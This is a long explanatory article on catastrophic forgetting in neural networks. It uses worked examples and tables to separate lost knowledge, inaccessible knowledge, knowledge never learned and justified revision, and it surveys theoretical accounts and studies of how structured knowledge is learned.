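# Forgotten or never learned: how knowledge changes in systems that keep learning

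## Forgotten, hidden or never learned: the distinctions

Continual learning is learning from material that arrives over time and changes, without retraining from the beginning. People do this all their lives, but artificial neural networks, the systems behind most current artificial intelligence, do it badly. When a network trains on new material, its performance on old material often drops sharply. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and the first experiments on it date from 1989. The drop is easy to measure, but its cause is harder to establish, because a learner can give the same wrong answer whether it has lost the knowledge, cannot reach it or never had it.

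### The histories behind a wrong answer

"Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?" is an example from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. The answer is Oasis. Suppose that a language model, a network that has learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next, names another band. Several histories could lie behind the error:

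- The training text never mentioned the concert.
- The text mentioned it, but the model did not acquire the fact, perhaps because the mention was rare or the model too small.
- The model acquired the fact, and later training erased it.
- The model acquired the fact and still stores it, but this question does not bring it out.
- The model used to answer "Oasis" and then changed its answer for a good reason, because later and better material named someone else. In that case the answer key is out of date.

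A model can also know two things but not how they are connected. For example, it may describe Oasis at length and place the Boardwalk in the right city, yet have no link between the two.

"Structural absence" is a convenient label for knowledge, or links between pieces of knowledge, that the learner never acquired. The phrase has no settled meaning, and no related term means quite the same thing. Calderon and colleagues use "encoding failure" for a fact that a model can neither complete in its original passage nor answer questions about. Because they test finished models, the term includes facts that were never in the training text, facts the model saw but did not learn, and facts that later training erased. *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning* (Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues, 2018) introduced "intransigence" to mean a model's inability to learn a new task, which covers teaching that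 failed but not teaching that never happened. The everyday phrase "knowledge gap" applies to almost any missing item, whether or not the learner ever had it.

Some failures are hard to classify even with good terms. A language model may state that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk yet fail when asked who first played there, a pattern known as the reversal curse. Training may have built the link in one direction only, in which case the model never learned the reverse link. Calderon and colleagues instead class the error as a failure of recall, because the models they tested did no worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they could pick the answer from a list. However, picking an answer from a list is easier than producing it, and a weak association might be enough.

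Justified revision can look exactly like loss, so it needs separate treatment. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, require a measure of forgetting to exclude such revisions. One of their examples is a program that searches for the lowest value of some quantity and revises its expectations when it finds a lower one, without discarding any evidence. They propose testing a learner by training it on its own predictions. These data contain nothing new, so a learner that loses nothing should on average predict the same things afterwards. They prove that a learner passes if it exactly follows Bayes' rule, the formula in probability theory for revising beliefs on new evidence. Networks trained by the usual methods fail. A learner that never changes also passes, because it has learned nothing that it could forget.

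The remedy depends on which of these happened. If the model never learned a fact, it needs more data or a larger size. If it stored the fact but can't retrieve it, Calderon and colleagues suggest working on how the model uses what it already holds, and more data of the same kind may be wasted.

### Available and accessible memories

Psychologists distinguished lost memories from unreachable ones decades before anyone applied the distinction to language models. The standard experiment is by Tulving and Pearlstone (1966), in *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*. In their terms, a memory is available if its trace is still in storage, and accessible if the person can retrieve it under the conditions of the test.

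High-school students in the Toronto area, 929 of whom were included in the analysis, listened to lists of 12, 24 or 48 words. A category name came before each word or small group of words, such as "weapons" before "bomb" and "cannon", but the students knew that they had to remember only the words. Half of each class then received a sheet listing the category names, and the other half a sheet with blank numbered lines. Both halves had heard the same recording under the same instructions, so any difference in their scores had to come from retrieval.

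Category names helped most on the longest list with one word per category. Students with blank sheets recalled about 16 of the 48 words, while students given the category names recalled about 35, a gain of 126%. The first group must have had those extra words in memory too, since both groups had learned the list in the same way. When the students with blank sheets later got the category names, they also recalled more words, though never as many as the students who had the names from the start.

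Some of the gain could come from guessing, since someone who reads "weapons" may write "bomb" without remembering it. Tulving and Pearlstone checked this with published norms of how often people produce each word in response to its category. On the 24-word list where the names helped least, guessing could account for about 0.16 of a word, and the actual gain was more than ten times that. The names helped students recall words from more categories, but not more words per category. When students recalled at least one word from a category, they recalled an average of 2.32 words from it, with or without the names.

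In this experiment, successful recall after a cue is evidence that the memory was in storage, but failure doesn't show that it was absent. A better cue might have worked, though Tulving and Pearlstone did not rule out that some traces had decayed or that later words had erased them. Koriat (2000) later restated the general point that people hold far more in memory than they can retrieve at any one moment.

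They also explained that they had not asked students to recognise the words because recognising a word may take less information than producing it. In a recognition test, the person is given the word and only has to judge whether it was on the list. The same reservation applies to multiple-choice tests of language models. The completion test that Calderon and colleagues use for encoding is closer to using category names as cues, because they give the model the original passage only up to the point where the answer should appear.

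### What a network stores, and where

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. *Three types of incremental learning* (van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias, 2022), for example, uses a small network to read handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of small grey images. Each image enters as 784 brightness values, one per pixel. The first layer has 400 units. Each unit multiplies every brightness value by its own weight for that value, adds up the products, and passes on the sum if it is positive or zero otherwise. A second layer of 400 units does the same with the output of the first. The last layer combines those 400 numbers into ten scores, one per digit, and a final formula converts the scores into probabilities. With ten outputs, the network has roughly 478,000 weights.

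The 400 numbers that reach the last layer are the network's representation of the image, meaning the pattern of internal activity an input produces before the network gives an answer. The last layer is the readout. A network can fail in either part. The representation may no longer differ between a 3 and an 8, or it may differ as clearly as before while the readout assigns the wrong labels.

Training starts from random weights and proceeds in steps. In each step the network receives a small batch of labelled examples, 128 images in this case. A loss function measures how wrong its answers are; the usual one is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label, averaged over the batch. Calculus then yields the gradient, a list that shows for every weight how the loss would change if that weight grew slightly. The training program moves each weight a little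 in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version,

new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient).

The gradient depends only on the current batch. If a weight's current value helps the network recognise 0s but a different value would help it recognise 3s, a batch of 3s will move the weight towards that value, even if that makes the network worse at recognising 0s.

In sequential training, the program takes all its steps on the first task, then all its steps on the second, without returning to the first. The digit network took 2,000 steps on each pair of digits. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) point out in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that the same network can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed together. The forgetting therefore comes from the order of training rather than a lack of capacity.

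### Three settings for the same sequence

How much a network seems to forget depends on what it has to do in the test. The 2022 paper by van de Ven and colleagues separates three settings, which one sequence of tasks can illustrate. The network trains on the ten digits in five pairs, one pair after another, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3.

In task-incremental learning, the tester tells the network which pair of digits an image comes from, and the network only chooses between those two. In domain-incremental learning, the network always has the same two possible answers, for example "even" or "odd", and isn't told the pair. In class-incremental learning, the network has to identify the digit out of all ten.

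The researchers trained the network in sequence with no protection against forgetting, and compared it with one that saw all the digits at once.

| Setting | Guessing | Trained in sequence | Trained on everything at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 50% | 84% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | 50% | 60% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | 10% | 20% | 98.2% |

The sequential training column shows averages over all five pairs, which can be compared only alongside the guessing column. Even then, the scores can mislead. A network that identified every digit in the last pair correctly and every earlier digit incorrectly would have a class-incremental score of 20%, twice what guessing would give.

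The class-incremental setting also gives a clear example of a connection that was never learned. A network that learns to tell 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3, never has a training step that compares a 1 with a 2. Protecting the old knowledge does not supply that comparison. Elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, scored 99% in the task-incremental setting but 21% in the class-incremental one, hardly better than no protection. Van de Ven and colleagues suggest that the missing comparison is the reason. Replay, which mixes old examples into the new training, allows the comparison and reached 89% with 100 stored images per digit. This result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because replay also refreshes what the network already knew.

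### The accuracy table

Most research on continual learning records its results in the same kind of table. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced an influential version. After training on each task, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test the network on every task, including those still to come. The entry a(i,j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i, and T is the number of the last task. Each row shows the accuracy on all tasks at one point in training, and each column shows how the accuracy on one task changes over time. They also record the accuracy on each task before any training.

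Forgetting of task j is the accuracy just after learning it minus the accuracy at the end:

forgetting of task j = a(j,j) − a(T,j).

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato reverse the sign of the same difference, average it over all tasks except the last, and call the result backward transfer. A negative value means that later training hurt performance on earlier tasks, and a positive value means that it helped.

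Other definitions measure the drop from a different starting accuracy. Chaudhry and colleagues subtract the current accuracy from the network's best accuracy on the task before the current stage. In their example, accuracy on the first of four tasks runs 0.7, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5. The standard measure gives 0.2, and theirs gives 0.3 because it starts from the later peak of 0.8. However, the best of several noisy measurements tends to be high partly by chance. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) follows 100 tasks and includes the final measurement when finding the best, so its measure of forgetting can't be negative. It reports forgetting alongside final accuracy and accuracy immediately after learning.

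Learning and retention need separate figures because an average of final accuracies combines the two. The 2024 chapter by van de Ven and colleagues gives an extreme case in which one model scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second, and another model scores the reverse. Both average 50%, but the first model has forgotten the first task, while the other has failed to learn the second.

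In a less extreme case, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a plain network, with no protection against forgetting, on 20 tasks of rotated digits. With one pass over each task's examples, it ended at an average accuracy of 0.53 with a backward transfer of −0.08. With five passes, it ended at 0.43 with a backward transfer of −0.40. Average accuracy just after learning, calculated from these figures, was about 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five. The network given five passes was 0.20 ahead just after learning but 0.10 behind at the end, so it would seem to have learned less if judged by final accuracy alone.

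In a made-up example that combines the histories and the table, three learners go through a sequence of three tasks. The second task has ten answer options, and the tester always says which task a question belongs to, so guessing scores 10%. One learner skips the second task, another trains on it without success, and the last masters it before moving on to the third task.

| Learner | Task 2 accuracy after stage 1, a(1,2) | After stage 2, a(2,2) | After stage 3, a(3,2) | Forgetting |
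|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sat out task 2 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Trained without success | 10% | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| Trained to 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 80 points |

All three learners have the same final accuracy. The stage 2 column shows which one had once mastered the task, but the other two have identical rows and can be distinguished only by a record of what each was trained on. Intransigence does not distinguish them either. Chaudhry and colleagues measure it as the accuracy of a reference model trained on all the data so far, minus a(j,j). If the reference model reaches 92%, the gap is 82 points for both learners, although one of them was never trained on the task.

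The table also can't show what happened to the learner that fell from 90% to 10%. Suppose there are two copies of it at its best. In one, further training scrambles the representation until the ten options look alike. In the other, someone replaces the readout with random weights and changes nothing else. Both copies now score about 10% and their rows in the table are practically the same, but the second copy's representation still separates the ten options as well as before. The two copies can't be distinguished under a definition based purely on behaviour. Sanati and colleagues accept this consequence in a similar case. Under their theory, it counts as forgetting if a trained classifier's output labels are swapped while its weights stay the same.

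Real networks sometimes resemble the copy with the damaged readout. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse*, Trivedi and Melwani (2026) trained an image network on ten tasks in sequence, and its accuracy on the first task fell from 55% to zero. When they froze everything except the readout and trained a new readout on the first task's images, accuracy rose to 41.5%. But the new readout learned from labelled examples, so part of its score may be new learning on top of features that are useful for images in general. New readouts attached to early layers reached 67%, higher than the network had originally achieved on the task, so the method clearly measures more than surviving knowledge.

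Stronger evidence that old knowledge survives comes from a case in which it returned without being retaught. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on two sets of invented biographies and then on new biographies alone. Recall of one old set collapsed and later partly recovered, so the recovered facts must have been in the network all along. Researchers call this kind of apparent loss spurious forgetting. Had training stopped when recall was lowest, accuracy alone would not have distinguished it from an ordinary loss.

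## Why learning new things overwrites old ones: the theory

Each training step follows the gradient of the current batch, which is computed without older material. The harm to an old task depends on how that task's loss changes when the weights move. The Taylor expansion, a standard approximation from calculus, splits this change into two parts.

### Slope and curvature

Suppose that a network has trained on task A and that training on task B then moves its weights by Δ, a list with one number per weight. Let g be the gradient of A's loss at the point where training on A stopped. Let H be the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that shows how this gradient changes as the weights move. For a small move,

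change in loss on A ≈ g·Δ + ½ Δ·HΔ.

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The slope term, g·Δ, is how much A's loss would change if its surface were a tilted plane. The curvature term, ½ Δ·HΔ, corrects for the bend in the surface.

A step on B moves the weights by minus the step size times B's gradient, so the slope term is minus the step size times the dot product of the two tasks' gradients. The step also lowers the loss on A if the gradients point in broadly the same direction, and raises it if they point in opposite directions. When an update for one item changes the answers to another, the effect is called interference.

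Once the network has fully learned A, its loss on A is at a minimum, so every entry of g is zero and only the curvature term remains. That term cannot be negative, because a negative value would mean that a nearby point had a lower loss. Later training can therefore improve performance on a half-learned task, but it can only leave performance on a fully learned one unchanged or make it worse, at least on the examples that the network trained on.

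*Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020) used this expansion to argue that a network forgets less if training on the first task ends in a wide, flat valley. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applied it to language models trained on one task after another, and derived an upper bound on the rise in loss of half the largest curvature in any direction times the squared length of Δ. Consistent with this bound, SaferDialogues, a dataset for making conversation safer, had lower curvature than other safety tasks and was linked to less forgetting.

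The limit assumes that the weights move in the worst possible direction. Most loss surfaces are steep in some directions and nearly flat in others, so a long move in a flat direction can do less damage than a short move in a steep one. In *Structural Origins of Catastrophic Forgetting in Self-Supervised Continual Learning*, Huang (2026) studied SwAV, a method for learning from images without labels, and found that forgetting was related to how closely the updates aligned with the old task's steep directions. The training method affects forgetting only through how it moves the weights, a point that *Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) makes in comparing ordinary gradient training with methods that estimate the gradient by trying out small changes to the weights.

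### Two facts and two weights

A learner with two weights, w, is enough to show how learning one fact can overwrite another. It takes two numbers, x, as input and outputs w·x. Fact A has input (1, 0) and target 1, and fact B has input (0.6, 0.8) and target −1. The loss is half the squared error. Both weights start at zero, and the learner trains on each fact in turn until its output matches the target.

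After training on A, w = (1, 0). The learner then outputs 0.6 for B, which is 1.6 too high. The gradient for a fact is the error times the input, so training on B can move the weights only along (0.6, 0.8). That input has length 1, so subtracting 1.6 × (0.6, 0.8) fully corrects the error and gives w = (0.04, −1.28). The learner now outputs the correct value of −1 for B, but its output for A has fallen from 1 to 0.04.

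The curvature term predicts this damage exactly. A's loss has a curvature of 1 along the first weight and 0 along the second. Training on B changed the first weight by −0.96, so the loss on A rises by ½ × 0.96², or about 0.46. The change of −1.28 in the second weight did not affect the loss on A.

In practice the correction takes many small steps, and the early ones raise A's loss only slightly. With a step size of 0.1, the first step on B adds 0.005. After that step, A is no longer at its minimum and its gradient opposes B's, so the next step adds more, 0.012. The curvature term gives the total of these increases.

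This loss was avoidable, because the weights (1, −2) answer both facts correctly and the learner could have reached them from (1, 0) by changing only the second weight. But gradient training makes the smallest change that gives a correct answer on B, a move of length 1.6 instead of 2, and that move also changes the first weight, which the answer to A depends on. Some methods for limiting forgetting steer updates in directions that leave earlier answers unchanged.

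The learner has not lost everything about A, although its answer of 0.04 is very close to the 0 that an untrained learner would give. A learner that starts with zero weights and trains only on B ends with w = (−0.6, −0.8) and answers −0.6 to A. The two sets of weights differ by (0.64, −0.48). This difference is the trace of A that training on B could not change, because it is at right angles to B's input. The answer of 0.04 is the sum of 0.64 from the trace and −0.6 from what the learner learned from B. The trace would also make A quicker to relearn, an effect called savings.

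If the inputs for A and B are at right angles, learning B erases nothing learned from A. Suppose B's input is (0, 1) and its target is still −1. After A, the learner answers 0 to B, and correcting this gives w = (1, −1). The learner still answers 1 to A. A learner that trains only on B ends with w = (0, −1), so the two learners' weights differ by (1, 0), which is everything the first learner learned from A.

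Learning B lowers the answer to A by the overlap between the inputs times the error on B, here 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96. Overlap alone does no harm. If B's target were 0.6, the learner would already answer it correctly and would not change. Because the damage depends on both overlap and error, similar tasks don't always interfere more, or always less, than dissimilar ones. If B's target stays at −1 while its input moves closer to A's, the damage grows. If both targets follow one underlying rule, such as the weights (1, −2), similar inputs have similar targets and leave less to correct. Under that rule, the damage is greatest when the inputs are 45 degrees apart, where A's answer falls to 0, and it disappears when the inputs are at right angles or coincide.

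*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (2022) analyses the general case, in which a linear learner with more weights than it needs trains to completion on each task in turn. If the tasks are unrestricted, some sequences cause the worst possible forgetting. The paper also studies tasks that recur. Repetition helps in the two-fact example. If the learner trains on A and then B again, its answer to A falls to 0.65, compared with 0.04 the first time, and with further rounds the weights approach (1, −2). *The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Overparameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) derives an exact formula for expected forgetting from how much the inputs change between tasks and how many spare dimensions the learner has. The formula's predictions matched the average over 1,000 randomly generated changes of task.

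With more than two tasks, the damage does not simply add up. *Local vs Global continual learning* (2024) shows that each new update introduces a cross term, which depends on where earlier updates have moved the weights. A network can therefore recover an old answer by accident. Suppose a third fact raises the first weight in the example by 0.5. If A were still intact, this would raise its loss by 0.125. After B, however, it moves A's answer from 0.04 back to 0.54 and lowers A's loss by about 0.36.

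### How well the approximation holds in networks

Real networks rarely stop exactly at a minimum, so the slope term does not vanish. Kwapong (2026), in *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?*, measured both terms in image networks 20 steps into training on a new task. In three setups where the networks had reached 97–99% accuracy on old tasks, the slope term made up 25–35% of their combined size when forgetting was slow and 10–12% when it was fast. The share should be lower when forgetting is fast, because the slope term grows in proportion to the distance moved and the curvature term grows with its square. In a small network that had reached only 78% accuracy on its old tasks, the share was 57% when forgetting was slow and 23% when it was fast.

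Kwapong also tried to predict forgetting without the old data. At the end of the old task, the program stored the gradient and the 20 main directions of curvature. During the first 20 of roughly 400 steps on the new task, it combined these with the new task's gradient and curvature to measure how much the order of two small training steps matters. When forgetting was slow and the old task was well learned, this measure ranked the runs by forgetting with a correlation of 0.70–0.81, where 1 is a perfect ranking. For the half-learned tasks, the correlation was −0.12, so the measure was useless for prediction.

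The stored summary had a different limit when forgetting was fast. On one set of image tasks, its correlation was only 0.46, compared with 0.81 for the same quantity recalculated from the old data. The weights had moved so far that the stored curvature no longer described the surface around them. The two-fact learner never has this problem, because its curvature is the same everywhere.

### Forgetting as inconsistency

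The expansion measures damage to a chosen task and treats the old targets as correct, so it cannot distinguish a loss from a justified revision. Sanati and colleagues start from four requirements for a definition of forgetting that avoids this problem. It should measure the loss of learned information rather than success at a task, since a learner can perform well with outdated beliefs. It should not count justified revisions or wrong answers as forgetting. It should cover abilities, such as recognising digits that were not in the training set, as well as past observations. It should describe the learner rather than its environment, although the environment can affect how much the learner forgets.

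They test a learner by training it on its own predictions and comparing its predictive distribution before and after. This distribution is the set of probabilities the learner gives to possible future observations and answers. They train many copies of the learner this way and average the copies' predictions. The learner is consistent if this average matches the original predictions, and the size of any mismatch is its propensity to forget. In the experiments, they used 1,000 copies and up to 40 updates, and usually measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

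Averaging over the outcomes a learner expects separates loss from revision. Suppose a learner follows Bayes' rule and initially treats every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, so it gives heads a probability of ½. Observing one head raises this to ⅔, and observing one tail instead lowers it to ⅓. The learner expects each outcome half the time, so its average prediction after an imagined flip is still ½ and the learner is consistent. A long run of real heads would change its prediction a great deal, but the change would come from outside evidence. In one of Sanati and colleagues' thought experiments, a coin lands on tails after ten heads, which may surprise the learner but involves no forgetting.

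A Bayesian learner also solves the two-fact problem. Suppose it starts with a bell-shaped spread of possible values around zero for each weight and treats both facts as exact. Fact A fixes the first weight at 1 and leaves the second open. Fact B then fixes the second weight at −2. The learner's best guess has moved by 2, further than the gradient learner's 1.6, but both answers are right. Sanati and colleagues also conclude, from a linear example with four observations, that weights can change without a loss of information. Their exact Bayesian learner reached the same predictions whatever the order of the observations, while gradient descent and a simplified Bayesian method did not. They leave open whether any other useful learning rule has this property.

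Their main experiments applied the measure to small networks that fitted curves, classified points or generated new points. All of these networks showed some propensity to forget, even though the source of the data never changed. In a test where a network learned one class of points and then another, the measure rose sharply at the switch. In a program learning to balance a pole by trial and error, it rose and fell with the program's training error.

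When the researchers varied the size of the network, or how much of each training step carried over into the next, training was most efficient at an intermediate level of forgetting. Of four kinds of network trained on small photographs, the one that forgot most also classified best. Larger batches, however, both reduced forgetting and made learning more efficient. Each of these comparisons also changed other aspects of training, so they do not establish that forgetting itself speeds up learning.

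The definition has odd consequences. According to the paper, a classifier built to reverse its labels at every step does not forget, because it is expected to reverse them. A clock that replaces each time with the next doesn't forget either, although it keeps no record of earlier times. More importantly, the measure is of limited use for diagnosing a wrong answer, because it describes how a learner would respond to imagined data. It can show that a network is prone to losing information at some point in training, but not whether a particular change, such as a new answer to the question about the Boardwalk, was a loss or a correction.

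### Forgetting as damage to a task

Like the expansion, Störk's *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (2026) analyzes how a particular update affects a particular task. The basic result assumes that only the readout learns while the representations stay fixed, that some readout weights solve the old task perfectly, and that the network trains to convergence on a squared loss. Forgetting then equals the curvature term exactly, as in the two-fact example. An update causes no forgetting if it stays in directions that the old task's representations do not use. If the two tasks share a direction and need different weights along it, no update can reach the best weights for the new task without harming the old one.

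Störk checked the formula on 160 random pairs of tasks, and it matched the measured forgetting to within computer precision. On handwritten digits with a fixed random representation, the correlation between predicted and measured forgetting was 0.999. The first assumption fails when the whole network trains, and in deeper networks the correlation fell to between 0.2 and 0.4. Averaging the curvature along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones restored a correlation of 1.00. The averaged formula is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any network with a smooth loss. However, using it requires the new weights and measurements of the old task's loss along the line, so it can explain forgetting only after it has happened.

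Störk also divides the loss remaining after training on a series of tasks into three parts. Incompatibility is the loss that even the best possible single predictor would have, because the tasks demand different answers to inputs it cannot tell apart. Capacity is the additional loss of the best model of the kind in use. Control is the rest, which comes from how the training was done. Variations on the two-fact example illustrate the division. In each, the learner trains on A and then on B, and ends with no loss on B.

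| Case | Final loss | Incompatibility | Capacity | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts A and B as before | 0.46 | 0 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Both facts have input (1, 0), with targets 1 and −1 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Facts A and B, but only the first weight can change | 3.56 | 0 | 0.94 | 2.61 |

In the original example, all the loss comes from control, since the weights (1, −2) fit both facts. If the same input has opposite targets, the best single answer is 0, which leaves a loss of ½ on each fact whatever the training method. If the learner has only one adjustable weight, it cannot represent both facts even though they are compatible.

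The division matters because each part has a different remedy. In Störk's simulations, no change of training method reduced the capacity loss, but doubling the number of features from 12 to 24 eliminated it. A better training method cut the control loss from 4.65 to 2.15 and left the incompatibility unchanged.

Störk then applied the division to two language models, one with 410 million weights and one with about a billion, trained on four kinds of text in sequence. Training changed only small added sets of weights, called adapters. A classifier could tell the four kinds of text apart almost perfectly, so a single predictor could in principle identify the kind of text and adjust its predictions to it. Incompatibility could therefore explain at most about 3% of the observed forgetting in the smaller model and 1% in the larger.

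The other 97% or more was "avoidable in principle", but only by an ideal predictor. By a related measure, about 60% of the smaller model's forgetting and 40% of the larger one's was capacity loss, which persisted even when the model trained on all the texts together. Larger adapters did not reduce this loss, and Störk attributes it to the shared frozen weights and the difficulty of joint training. These figures come from two or three runs per condition and assume that joint training found the best weights possible for the model. If it didn't, some of what was counted as capacity loss was control loss.

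### Losing noise and losing knowledge

Once a network has fully learned a task, later changes to its weights can only worsen its performance on the training examples, but they can still improve its performance on unseen ones. Training brings the slope of the training loss to zero, but the loss on unseen examples may still have a slope at the same weights. This happens when the network has memorised errors in its training data.

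A wrongly recorded target in the two-fact example produces the effect. Suppose the true answers follow the weights (1, −2), but someone recorded A's target as 3 instead of 1. After training on A, w = (3, 0). The learner then answers 1.8 to B, whose correct target is −1, and the correction changes w to (1.32, −2.24). This moves its answer to A from 3 to 1.32. The loss on A rises from 0 to 1.41 when measured against the recorded target, which looks like forgetting, but falls from 2 to 0.05 when measured against the true answer.

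Störk found the same pattern in simulations of a learner with enough weights to fit every training example, including random errors in the targets. On average over ten runs, training on a second task raised the loss on the first task's training examples by 1.99 but lowered the loss on unseen examples of that task by 3.37. Störk calls the change on unseen examples knowledge loss, which is negative here because the learner improved. Memorisation loss is the change on training examples minus the change on unseen examples, which is 5.36.

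Protecting the wrong examples can therefore do harm. Störk compared two versions of a method that blocks updates that would raise the loss on a reference set. When the reference set contained training examples, the method also protected the memorised errors, and the final loss on unseen examples of the old task was 22.0. When the reference set contained separate examples, that loss was 8.3, and the learner also did better on the new task. The advantage disappeared when the separate set had only 30 examples, too few to determine the true rule.

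Störk concludes that part of the forgetting reported in benchmarks is the removal of noise. The simulations show that this can happen, but not how common it is, because they used deliberately corrupted targets. Noise removal can be mistaken for forgetting only in measurements made on training examples, so an accuracy table is unaffected if its test examples are new to the network and correctly labeled.

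### Where the two accounts disagree

Sanati and colleagues' account requires a learner whose predictions are probabilities and a source of inputs for the imagined training, but no old task or correct answers. Störk's account requires a set of old examples with reference answers and, for its simplest formula, a learner that has fully mastered them. The accounts can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same update.

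In the two-fact example, suppose the learner's answer follows a bell curve centred on w·x, with a fixed spread. Sanati and colleagues' test would draw an answer to B from this curve and train the learner on it. Across many draws, the answer to A keeps the same average, but its variance grows by 36%, the square of the 0.6 overlap, so the learner has some propensity to forget A. If the inputs are at right angles, the variance does not grow, and A is safe on both accounts. However, the propensity is the same whether B's real target is −1 or 0.6, while Störk's measure gives a loss of 0.46 for −1 and zero for 0.6. If the learner's answers had no spread, training on them would never require a correction, so it would have no propensity to forget. Training on B with a target of −1 would still lower its answer to A to 0.04.

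The disagreement runs the other way when a revision is justified. If good new evidence shows that an old answer was wrong, a Bayesian learner changes its answer and, by Sanati and colleagues' definition, forgets nothing. Under Störk's measure, the loss on the old task rises, which counts as forgetting, unless someone first corrects the reference answers. The disagreement can reverse again when a network has memorised noise. If careless updating erases a memorised error, the network has lost information under Sanati and colleagues' definition, which ignores whether the information was correct, but the same change counts as an improvement when measured on unseen examples.

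Both accounts are based on a learner's answers, so neither would reveal the trace (0.64, −0.48) in the two-fact learner's weights. Finding it required comparing those weights with the weights of a second learner trained only on B.

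## How structured knowledge grows and where it has gaps

The two-fact learner stores two separate answers, but most knowledge is more structured. Someone who hears that an unfamiliar animal is a bird can guess that it has feathers and lays eggs. A learner may lack part of this structure, sometimes only because it has not learned that part yet.

### Broad distinctions before fine ones

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, worked out the order in which a simple network learns structured knowledge. Given an item, such as a canary, the network predicts its properties, such as whether it can fly. It has two layers of weights that only multiply and add. A single layer could represent everything these two can, but it would learn in a different order.

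The four items in their example are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In the version below, 1 means the item has the property.

| | Grows | Moves | Has roots | Flies | Swims | Has bark | Has petals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Salmon | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Oak | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rose | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, splits such a table into patterns. Each pattern pairs a way of dividing the items with the properties that follow that division. Here one pattern groups all four items together, one separates animals from plants, one separates the canary from the salmon, and one separates the oak from the rose. Each pattern has a singular value, which measures its strength. The squares of these values are 7, 3, 1 and 1, in that order, and they add up to 12, the number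 of 1s in the table. The animal–plant distinction is stronger than the canary–salmon distinction because it accounts for more of the table.

Let s be the full strength of a pattern and a the strength that the network has learned so far. In Saxe and colleagues' solution,

growth rate of a = 2a(s − a) / τ,

where τ is a constant that depends on the step size and the number of examples. The factor (s − a) is the part still to be learned. The factor a appears because the correction to each layer is proportional to the weights in the other layer, so a network with tiny weights learns very slowly at first. During this slow start, a grows exponentially at a rate of 2s/τ, and strong patterns get through it sooner. The time needed is roughly proportional to 1/s.

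If every pattern starts at a strength of 0.001, the pattern common to all living things reaches half its full strength after 1.5τ, the animal–plant distinction after 2.2τ, and the two fine distinctions after 3.5τ. In a one-layer network, each pattern grows at a rate of (s − a)/τ, so all four patterns reach half strength after 0.7τ if they start from zero.

The order in which the network learns patterns affects its individual outputs. The next table shows its output for whether each item can fly, assuming for simplicity that it finishes learning each pattern before starting the next.

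| Patterns learned so far | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All living things | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Also animals and plants | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Also canary and salmon | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After learning to separate animals from plants, the network still gives the same answer for the canary and the salmon. It has never learned to tell them apart, although both have been in its training data from the start. A tester who first saw the network at this stage might mistakenly think it had forgotten the difference.

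The answers for the salmon begin at 0, which is correct, then rise and finally return to 0. They peak at about 0.38 rather than 0.5 because the stages overlap in practice. The early correct answer was not knowledge, since the untrained network answers 0 to everything, and the training data never changed. But to someone who tested only this question, the results would look like forgetting followed by recovery. Saxe and colleagues compare such temporary errors to young children's false beliefs, such as that worms have bones, and prove that a single-layer network never makes them.

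Some distinctions never emerge, however long training lasts. Saxe and colleagues studied categories hidden among random properties and found that learning depends on a quantity they call coherence:

coherence = signal-to-noise ratio × (items in category × properties in category) / √(all items × all properties).

The signal-to-noise ratio measures how much more often the category's properties occur among its members than among other items. If coherence is 1 or less, the network does not learn the category. With 1,000 items, 1,600 properties and a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties has a coherence of 1.26, so the network learns it. A category of 35 items and 35 properties has a coherence of 0.97, so the network never learns it, even though it sees every example.

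The exact solution applies to linear networks that start with almost no knowledge and train in small steps on a fixed set of examples with uncorrelated inputs. The order of learning seems to hold more widely. In an earlier simulation, a nonlinear network separated animals from plants first, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items.

### Gaps as holes in a network of concepts

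Saxe and colleagues could tell which distinction was missing because they had the complete table, but nobody has such a table for a child's vocabulary or a field of science. Some researchers therefore look for gaps in the shape of the knowledge acquired so far, which they represent as a network of linked concepts. This network is a diagram of what someone knows, not a neural network.

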